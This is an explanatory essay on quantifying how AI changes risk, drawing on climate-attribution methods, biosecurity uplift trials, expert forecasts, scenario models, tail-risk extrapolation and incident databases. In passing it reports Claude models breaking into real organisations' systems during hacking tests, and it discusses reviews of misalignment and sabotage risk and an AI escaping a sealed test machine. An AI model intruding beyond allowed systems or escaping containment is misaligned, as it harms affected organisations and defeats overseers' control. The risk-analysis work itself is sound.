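In July 2010 western Russia was more than 5°C hotter than normal. About 55,000 people died and the country lost a quarter of its crops. A year later Randall Dole and co-authors reported that the heatwave was "mainly natural in origin". Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the heat record would not have been set without the recent warming, and wrote that their results contradicted Dole's.

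Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) argued in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* that both approaches could be right, because one concerned how likely the heatwave was and the other how hot it was. They ran a climate model on volunteers' home computers, about 1,600 times for the 1960s and 1,200 for the 2000s. Heat like that of 2010 occurred about once in 99 years in the simulated 1960s and once in 33 years in the simulated 2000s, so the probability ratio was 3 and the attributable fraction was two thirds. But a heatwave expected once in 33 years was only about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. Natural variation accounted for the remaining 4°C or more of the 2010 temperature anomaly.

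Dole's team had asked why the heatwave was so hot, and Rahmstorf and Coumou had asked why such a record had become more frequent. If the tail of the temperature distribution is exponential with a scale of about 0.9°C, a 1°C shift triples the probability of exceeding a given extreme, so a small contribution to the size is consistent with a large one to the frequency. Otto and colleagues also suggested stating the 80% figure more clearly, as a fivefold increase in risk.

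The paper describes its numbers as illustrative. The model ran 3°C too hot for the region, and the result depended on the correction for this bias. A separate estimate in the paper, based on weather records, gave a ratio of three to four.

The same confusion could easily arise over AI. If voice cloning raises the loss from a typical phone scam by 20% but triples the number of scams with losses above $1 million, a bank looking at typical losses could call its effect minor, while an insurer looking at the largest losses could call it severe.

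### Marginal risk

AI researchers usually call the comparative question one of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models, whose weights anyone can download, as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, a chatbot that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if an encyclopedia does the same.

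In the framework proposed by Kapoor and colleagues, an analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then the existing risk and the existing defences. Only then does the analyst look for evidence of added risk, judge how easily new defences could reduce it, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six incomplete. These often left out the existing risk or the existing defences, and p₀ depends on both.

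They applied the framework and found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk from faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had already made such images possible, but a tuned open model let people with no skill make them of anyone they chose. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and is now hard to rely on. By 2026, Claude models were getting into real organisations' systems during hacking tests, although those models are closed.

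The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of how much risk a release adds. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a release that only duplicates a cheap and widely available capability adds minimal risk, but most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

An existing model is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to release a new one, because the existing model would stay in use if the new one were withheld. It is a poor baseline for forecasting because it shows only the latest change in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 10% over the one before, every comparison gives a ratio of 1.1, but the risk ends up at about 2.6 times its starting level.

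### Trials of human uplift

Climate scientists need models because they can't rerun the weather. AI researchers can do something closer to a real experiment by giving one group of people access to AI and withholding it from another. The effect is called uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as the change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

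Early trials found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in how workable attack plans were with and without AI. Both trials tested only planning, not laboratory work.

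*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

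The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Precision depends on the number of events, as it did with the three incidents in 141,006 test runs, and nine successes are too few to rule out a doubling. Partial progress was more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and a model that pooled all the tasks estimated a ratio of 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

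The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). The trial had 57 participants, and everyone knew which group they were in. Even so, the gap between 4.16 and 0.79 is a reason not to use a ratio measured on one step as the ratio for the whole chain.

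These ratios also become outdated quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and participants' notebooks. In one task, the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice at a stage that required no manual skill. Only 29 people in the AI group ended up with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The analysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

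Trials can also compare one AI model with another. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked them to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the gain from one model to the next and gives little information about the gain over having no AI.

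### Asking experts for both probabilities

Nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is an epidemic, so in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming particular AI capabilities and safeguards. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the results. The table gives the median expert answers and the ratios calculated from them.

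| Scenario | Annual risk | Ratio to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaking and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

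A ratio of 5 implies that 80% of the risk in that scenario is attributable to the capability, but the comparison isn't quite the one in the definition of p₀. The 0.3% already includes some chance that AI would reach the capability. If *q* is that chance, then

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × p₀

With *q* at 10%, p₀ is about 0.17% and the true ratio is 9. This correction is rough, because the median answers to different questions need not be consistent with each other. Learning that AI has passed a test is also different from causing it to pass. An expert who hears that AI matches top virologists will probably infer that it has improved at many other things, so the 1.5% estimate may include the risk from those improvements too.

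Most experts in the survey had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk for 2028 should now be 1.5%.

A later survey got a different result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts about the laboratory trial before the trial's results were known. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two surveys questioned different people and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that people give less weight to a test result once it has happened than when they imagine it.

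The same respondents expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks, a ratio of about 2.3. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked about imaginary future trials. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in skill would therefore bring only about a twofold rise in risk. One explanation is that novices account for only part of the risk. If a share *s* of the original risk depends on novices' skill and uplift multiplies that share by *u*, then

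PR = 1 − *s* + *s* × *u*

A ratio of 0.7/0.3 with *u* = 5 gives *s* as about one third. When respondents assumed that half the novices would succeed, ten times as many as in the 5% case, their median was 1.3%, which gives *s* as slightly over a third. The answers are therefore consistent with about two thirds of the risk coming from sources that novices' skill doesn't affect, such as laboratory accidents, which the question included.

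### Substitution and the missing world without AI

The attributable fraction of frauds or cyberattacks is the share in which criminals used AI (the AI share), multiplied by the proportion of those cases that would not have happened without it. Headlines about AI crime often give the AI share instead. If criminals used AI in 40 of 100 frauds, but would have committed 30 of those 40 anyway with ordinary phone calls and forged letters, there would have been 90 frauds without AI. The AI share is 40%, but the probability ratio is 100/90, or 1.11, and the attributable fraction is 10%.

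The laboratory trial accounted for substitution by letting its comparison group search the web. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI Incident Database accounts for substitution case by case with its but-for test, but its editors have to apply that test to published reports, which rarely include what a fraudster would have done otherwise.

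Researchers can't simulate a whole society without AI as they can simulate a climate without human greenhouse gas emissions. They could compare the present with the years before chatbots, much as Philip and colleagues use the late nineteenth century to approximate a world without warming. The climate comparison works because natural influences on global temperature have been small since then. But fraud has changed since 2019 for many reasons besides AI, including changes in how people pay and what banks check.

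AI incident records count harms, while most attribution studies concern the weather itself. Philip and colleagues are wary of attributing deaths to climate change because a society's preparedness often changes faster than the climate. In Paris and Barcelona, excess deaths from high temperatures more than halved after the cities introduced heat plans following the 2003 heatwave. Fraud complicates the comparison further because some defences against AI-enabled fraud would not exist without AI. A world without AI would lack those defences as well as the tools they stop, so some older frauds might succeed more often there.

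### Striking events are a biased sample

People ask for attribution studies after disasters, so the set of studied events is biased. Events that warming has made rarer happen less often, so researchers study them less. Philip and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers select events by the severity of their impact and never by the result they expect. They also usually leave the event that prompted the study out of the trend fit, because a record temperature at the end of a series steepens the trend.

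Choosing the place after the event creates a similar problem. Otto and colleagues point out that western Russia covers less than 1% of the world's land. A heatwave that comes once in 250 years at a given place could therefore happen somewhere every few years.

Choosing a period to study because it had many AI incidents can make the risk seem to have risen when it hasn't. Suppose incidents follow a Poisson process with a constant mean of 10 a month. The worst month of a year will have about 15 on average. An analyst who picks that month and divides its count by the usual 10 will report a ratio of about 1.5, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. Clustering would make the error larger. Incident records also leave out harms that AI prevented, such as frauds stopped by a bank's AI system, so studies that start from these records will tend to find that AI increases risk.

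### The storyline critique

Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of Extreme Climate Events*, proposed taking the weather pattern behind an extreme event as given and asking how a warmer atmosphere and ocean affected its impact. They argued that the pattern itself usually owes little to climate change, or at least that nobody can show otherwise, so asking whether warming made it more likely tends to give an inconclusive answer. Other researchers call their proposal the storyline approach. For example, Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Boulder, Colorado, in 2013 both drew on unusually warm seas, and human influence had contributed to that warmth.

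The two approaches answer different parts of one calculation. The probability of a disaster is the probability of the weather pattern multiplied by the probability of a disaster given that pattern, so

PR = (ratio for the pattern) × (ratio given the pattern)

A storyline study addresses only the second factor. If warming triples the chance that a storm of a certain kind causes a flood but makes such storms half as common, floods from those storms become 1.5 times as likely. A storyline study would show only the tripling, because it doesn't estimate how often such storms occur.

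Philip and colleagues agree that storylines help explain why an event was so severe. But they object that a storyline doesn't show how the frequency of similar events is changing, and that one unrepeatable event is hard to define robustly. Fixing the conditions can also mislead, because the conditions on the day of a disaster were close to ideal for producing it. Almost any change to a simulation, warmer or colder, may therefore make the disaster less likely. They recommend simulating a warmer world as a check. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes argue that neither approach is right or wrong in itself, and that the choice should depend on what people want to know.

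Most investigations of AI incidents are storylines. In a voice-cloning scam, for example, an investigator takes the scammer, the victim and the phone call as given, and asks whether the scam would have failed without the cloned voice. This can be very useful to a bank designing a defence, but it leaves out how many people became scammers because cloning made the work easy, which a forecaster also needs to know.

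### From a ratio to a forecast

A probability ratio describes a change that has already happened. Turning it into a forecast requires a baseline probability and a future value of whatever drives the change:

future probability = present probability × ratio between the future and the present

The Russian heatwave had an annual probability of about 3% in the simulated 2000s. If the tail were exponential, another 1°C of regional warming would triple the probability again, to about 9%, and half a degree would raise it to about 5%. With no further warming it would stay at 3%. The past ratio of 3 is the same in all three cases. Philip and colleagues recommend extending attribution studies into the future where possible, which climate scientists can do because they have simulations of future warming.

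For AI, the survey by Parry and colleagues provides the figures needed to estimate how much a change in capability alters risk. Respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. They put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if the success rate was 5% and 0.7% if it was 25%. Linear interpolation gives a risk of about 0.42% at a success rate of 11%, which is 1.4 times the risk at 5%.

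The baseline is far less certain than that ratio. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. A 1.4-fold increase would raise those figures to 0.007% and 1.4%. The range narrowed after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but they still had no record of comparable epidemics caused with AI's help to check the baseline against.

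The future value of the driver is also uncertain, and forecasters have misjudged it in both directions. They expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match the virologists on a test, then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The forecast of an 11% success rate in 2030 was also made before researchers found that newer models no longer make some of the errors that held participants back. If the rate instead reached 25% by 2030, the same straight line would give a risk of 0.7%.

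## The case for building estimates from mechanisms and tests

The biosecurity experts had no AI-assisted epidemics to count, and forecasters of most other AI catastrophes also have no past cases. Some of these forecasters therefore set incident history aside and use tests and expert judgement to estimate the chance of each step toward harm. The argument for this approach is strongest for new systems, since past systems may have caused no disasters only because they weren't capable of causing one.

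### When a clean record reflects limited capability

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its current models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

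If a model's clean record is explained by its limited capability, that record is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model would do serious damage if it could. Suppose also that a model with such aims would have a 90% chance of doing no serious damage in its first year, because it usually isn't able to. A clean first year then lowers the 10% only to 9.1%, which offers almost no reassurance about a more capable model with the same aims.

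Capability can also change between assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

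### Multiplying along a chain

The usual way to build an estimate without incident counts is a scenario risk model. The analyst describes one way that harm could happen, splits it into stages and multiplies:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × harm per success

Each p is the chance of completing a stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The table works through an invented case of criminals who break into company networks and demand a ransom.

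| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then reaching important systems | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then disabling them | 25% | 25% |
| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 40.5 |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $81 million |

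No factor rises by more than half, but the expected loss quadruples. A defender can also use the table to decide where to act. Halving either the number of attempts or the chance of reaching important systems would halve the loss, but one may be much cheaper than the other.

The analyst replaces each number with a distribution to carry uncertainty through the calculation. A computer draws one value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each of the six factors with AI has a 95% range from half to double its value in the table. If the errors are independent, the simulated annual losses have a 95% range of about $15 million to $440 million. Their average, about $118 million, is higher than the product of the table's values because high draws add more to the loss than low draws take away.

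However, errors are often related. An expert who overrates AI at one stage will probably overrate it at the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of factors, the range widens to between about $3.4 million and $1.9 billion.

Experts must also estimate each stage's success rate among only the attackers who passed the earlier stages. Suppose half the groups are skilled and half are not. Skilled groups get in 25% of the time and, once in, reach important systems 50% of the time. For unskilled groups, the rates are 5% and 10%. The simple averages are the 15% and 30% in the table, which multiply to 4.5%. But 6.5% of attempts pass both stages, because most of the attackers who get in are skilled. An expert's estimate for the second stage should therefore be 43%.

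### From benchmark scores to probabilities

A benchmark score does not by itself give the probability of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) pointed out that no existing cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to particular threats, such as a model running a ransomware attack on its own. It reported a pilot in which experts estimated this link using results from Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions. The paper cited as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert estimates in assessing the risks of power plants.

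The nonprofit SaferAI then applied the idea to whole attacks, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. The cyber study goes through these steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. For each scenario they estimate the risk without AI. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that real attackers use.
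3. They choose indicators of what a model can do. These are scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software for which companies have paid rewards.
4. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model with given scores. The study uses the Delphi method, in which panel members answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. Language models also play the part of experts, to produce more estimates than a human panel could.
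5. The researchers join the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, and draw samples from it to get a distribution of harm.

The output includes the proportional increase in expected harm due to AI and the tactics with the greatest uplift. The tactics may be more useful, because evaluators would know what to test. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* gives the example of lateral movement, in which an intruder tries to spread through a network after getting in. If few attackers can do this without AI, a model that is good at it could raise the risk far more than one that writes better phishing emails.

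Because the experts' estimates depend on benchmark scores, a forecaster can enter a new model's scores and get a new risk estimate without consulting the panel again. This stops working once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, because a much better model would then get about the same score. Agreement among ten simulated experts is also much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who have investigated different break-ins, because the simulated experts' answers all come from one language model and reflect the same training data.

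### Pricing disasters that have not happened

A scenario model covers only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making it a regular job to think of them. The paper starts from an exercise that US law already requires of insurers. In 2024, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The description includes the wind speed and is exact enough for insurers to look up which buildings and workers they cover in the area. The exercise does not include an estimate of how likely the attack is.

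Under the proposal, one team would write equally detailed accounts of AI catastrophes. Separate underwriters, the people who price insurance, would then assign each account a probability and a range of losses, and decision-makers would combine the results. Repeating the process identifies possible events that no one had imagined, so that underwriters can price them.

The underlying mathematics comes from insurance. Total losses up to time *t* are

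X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. N follows a Poisson process, so if λ is the annual rate, the expected annual loss is λ times the average Z. Suppose underwriters give one invented scenario a rate of 0.01 a year and a loss of $10 billion, and another a rate of 0.002 and a loss of $100 billion. The expected loss is $300 million a year, two thirds of it from the rarer event, and the chance of at least one of the two in ten years is 11%. An analyst who used only observed catastrophes would put both figures at zero.

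This basic model assumes that λ is constant, which is doubtful when AI systems are changing. If both rates grew by 20% a year, the ten-year chance would be 27% instead of 11%. Carpenter and colleagues also discuss extending the framework to risks that emerge or evolve. Underwriters could set new rates every year, as they do when a policy is renewed, but they would still need a reason to think that a rate had changed.

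Adding the rates of different scenarios counts some disasters twice if the scenarios overlap, for instance because both include a power cut caused by the same kind of attack. Detail may also mislead the underwriters, because every added detail makes a story less likely while often making it more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States than another group gave to the break alone. This effect could undermine the benefit Carpenter and colleagues expect from a structured account, which is to restrain excessive pessimism by limiting the probability anyone can give to an implausible event. Keeping the underwriters independent of the writers, as the proposal recommends, helps only if the underwriters resist the effect.

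### From a thousand test prompts to a million queries

For some failures, the developer can measure the mechanism directly by running the model. But a developer may test a chatbot on thousands of prompts before release, while its users will send billions.

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to extrapolate from one to the other, and reported forecasts that held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine the method in detail. For each test prompt, the tester estimates the probability *p* that the model's answer is harmful, which gives information even if no harmful answer has appeared. The tester then converts *p* into a score

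ψ = −log(−log p)

and looks at how quickly high scores become rare. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then on this scale the top of the distribution often follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Using the line means assuming an exponential tail, the middle case in the extreme value distributions that hydrologists use. The tester fits the line to the highest scores, perhaps the top ten, and extends it to prompts too rare to appear in the test. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts and the others come from the line.

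| Share of prompts at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 18% |

Averaging over all prompts on this line gives a probability *q* of about 6.6 harmful answers per million queries. The chance of at least one in *n* independent queries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nq)

Testing each of the 1,000 prompts once would have a 0.7% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The chance rises to 48% over 100,000 queries and above 99% over a million. About 60% of the expected failures come from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, the part of the curve that the tester has never observed.

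The method needs an estimate of *p* for each prompt, and asking the model once isn't enough to get one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

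An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very good judge will make mistakes over 10,000 attempts. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer through error alone. Olmo's result suggests that the judge did better than this, because even if false alarms caused all of its 17.9%, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about two answers per 100,000. If the judge is about as reliable on the other models, false alarms cannot explain most of Llama's 74%.

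Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from that version, and correct for the alteration. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give counts as one thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They estimated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The original model would usually give no harmful answers in that many samples. They also found that estimates from a test set could accurately predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside it.

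Schwarzer and Niekum got less encouraging results. They scored real user prompts marked as toxic by the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and used it to forecast the highest score among another 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

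They trace the error to three sources. Chance variation among the highest test scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the true scores curve above the line, so the forecast is too low. It is also too low if deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks.

In the example above, suppose that one user query in 10,000 contains a new trick that works half the time. The trick would raise expected failures in a million queries from about 7 to about 57. A test of 1,000 prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including the trick, and results from the other prompts would not reveal it.

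All these experiments drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Real users may write prompts unlike the developer's, and they learn from one another what works. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate from last month's prompts can therefore be wrong even if the tester measured every probability correctly.

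Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its riskiest scores fall along the line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. For one small model on the toxic prompts, the typical reduction was a factor of 3.3. The training may make a model's failures easier to forecast, but a kind of prompt absent from both training and testing could still cause unexpected failures.

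### Checking a chain against the record

Supporters of base rates object that a long chain of guesses looks more precise than it is. In the ransomware example, six factors, each uncertain by a factor of two, produced a high estimate of annual losses that was thirty times the low one. The objection is weaker for the ratio of losses with AI to losses without it, because factors that AI leaves unchanged cancel out, as they do in attribution. The 4.05-fold rise in losses does not depend on the $2 million loss per attack or on the chance of disabling important systems.

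Omissions are harder to deal with because the simulated range doesn't include them. Leaving out a stage that attackers must complete makes the estimate too high, while leaving out an entire route to harm makes it too low. The second mistake is probably more common, since analysts study the routes they know. Before Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests, a risk model might well have included an AI model escaping from a sealed test machine, but could easily have left out engineers connecting the machine to the internet by mistake. If the estimates for known scenarios are about right, their total is best read as a lower estimate of the whole risk.

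Expert probabilities are also hard to score. If a panel gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance per year and none happens, the panel could have been right, ten times too high or ten times too low. But some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe can be tested within months. The forecasters who expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial could compare that figure with the actual 5%. If a panel is badly wrong about the steps that have been tested, its estimates for the other steps deserve less trust.

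Incident records are useful here even when they contain no catastrophes. Suppose the estimate that 30% of intruders reach important systems carries as much weight as ten observed cases, and investigators then find that 12 of 80 intruders did so. The combined estimate is (3 + 12)/(10 + 80), or about 17%. Using this estimate in the chain lowers the expected annual loss with AI from $81 million to $45 million. The true share may be even lower, because the investigators' sample may omit intruders who gave up early and were never noticed or reported. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* likewise predicts that risk models will depend less on expert judgement as data become available.

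METR uses deployment experience in a similar way. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and said it would have been less confident without the weeks of deployment with no major incident. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that model automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Its own evidence included the lack of public reports to the contrary. Millions of users test a model's abilities broadly, so a few uneventful weeks can support the claim that its capabilities are limited.

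A period without incidents is evidence only against high incident rates. Five years without a catastrophe would have an 8% chance under a scenario model that predicts one every two years, but a 95% chance under a model that predicts one per century.

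## Does a rising count mean a rising risk?

The AI Incident Database's annual count more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Whether AI became riskier depends partly on whether "risk" means total harm or harm per use. If use triples while the average harm per use halves, total harm still rises by half. An insurer covering all users would look at the total, while someone deciding whether to use the system would look at the harm per use.

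Some researchers who monitor AI incidents conclude that raw counts can't support a numerical forecast of harm until someone measures use and reporting. Two papers from 2026 propose interim methods. Abraham and colleagues borrow from disease surveillance, while *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, classifies the direction of a harm instead of forecasting its size. The papers are not independent, since three people worked on both, including Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the database's editorial guide.

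Reporting has changed. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny. The same article gives an eightfold increase in reports of malicious use since 2022, but 2022 is a poor starting year. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) notes that fewer reports entered the database that year and attributes the drop to data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. Some of the eightfold increase may therefore be a return to normal collection.

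A general increase in reporting can't fully explain the rising total. It would also have raised reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination, but those fell in 2025. Either those harms became rarer or journalists moved on to other subjects.

### Comparing news reports with mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which news-based counts can be checked. Companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of these reports with the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

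The collision reports and the news-based series had a correlation of 0.123, so one accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the news-based series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not significant, so slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. An algorithm for detecting lasting changes in a series found five in the collision reports and three in the news-based series, but only two of the dates matched.

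A news-based incident count can rise while collision reports fall. When Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news-based count rose slightly over the next six months because journalists were writing about the suspension.

The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025 and counts 85 months, but that period has only 74. A period of 85 months from January 2019 would end in January 2026, eleven months after the news-based series ends. If those extra months were counted as months without incidents, the correlation is slightly off. With either number of months, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to just over 0.3.

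A low correlation was likely in any case, because the database has at most four self-driving incidents a month. Suppose collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists cover a random 7% of them. The expected correlation is then only about 0.4, even though the share covered stays constant. The observed correlation is lower still, which may be partly because the two series count different things. The news-based series includes incidents outside California and incidents with Tesla's driver assistance, and one of its 75 entries is about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire.

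The comparison is therefore good evidence that a few news stories can't track collisions from month to month, but weaker evidence about annual totals for all AI incidents, which now average 30 a month.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the news-based count by the miles that companies reported to California. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate appeared to fall by 0.023 each month, from about 2.2 to 1.1 over the four years. But if the true rate were constant, a trend at least this steep would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.274). The 95% interval extends to a rise of about 0.9 per million miles over the same period.

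These data are too limited to support the paper's suggestion that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. The raw count was flat over the same period, so there was no rise to explain. The mileage also leaves out much of the driving. Waymo alone drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues, more than the paper's total for four years.

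Even the trend in the raw count depends on the method. Over the full series from 2014 to 2025, a straight-line fit shows no significant change (p = 0.775), while a negative binomial model in the paper's appendix gives a 44% rise every 37 months (p = 0.007).

### Phases instead of forecasts

Public health agencies often have to act before they know how many people are ill, so they describe an epidemic by its phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI incidents.

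| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and rare relative to use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents per use settle at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls keep incidents rare and mild |

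One procedure corrects recent months for late reports, divides incident counts by exposure where possible, and adjusts for media attention. It then labels each month by its level and three-month trend.

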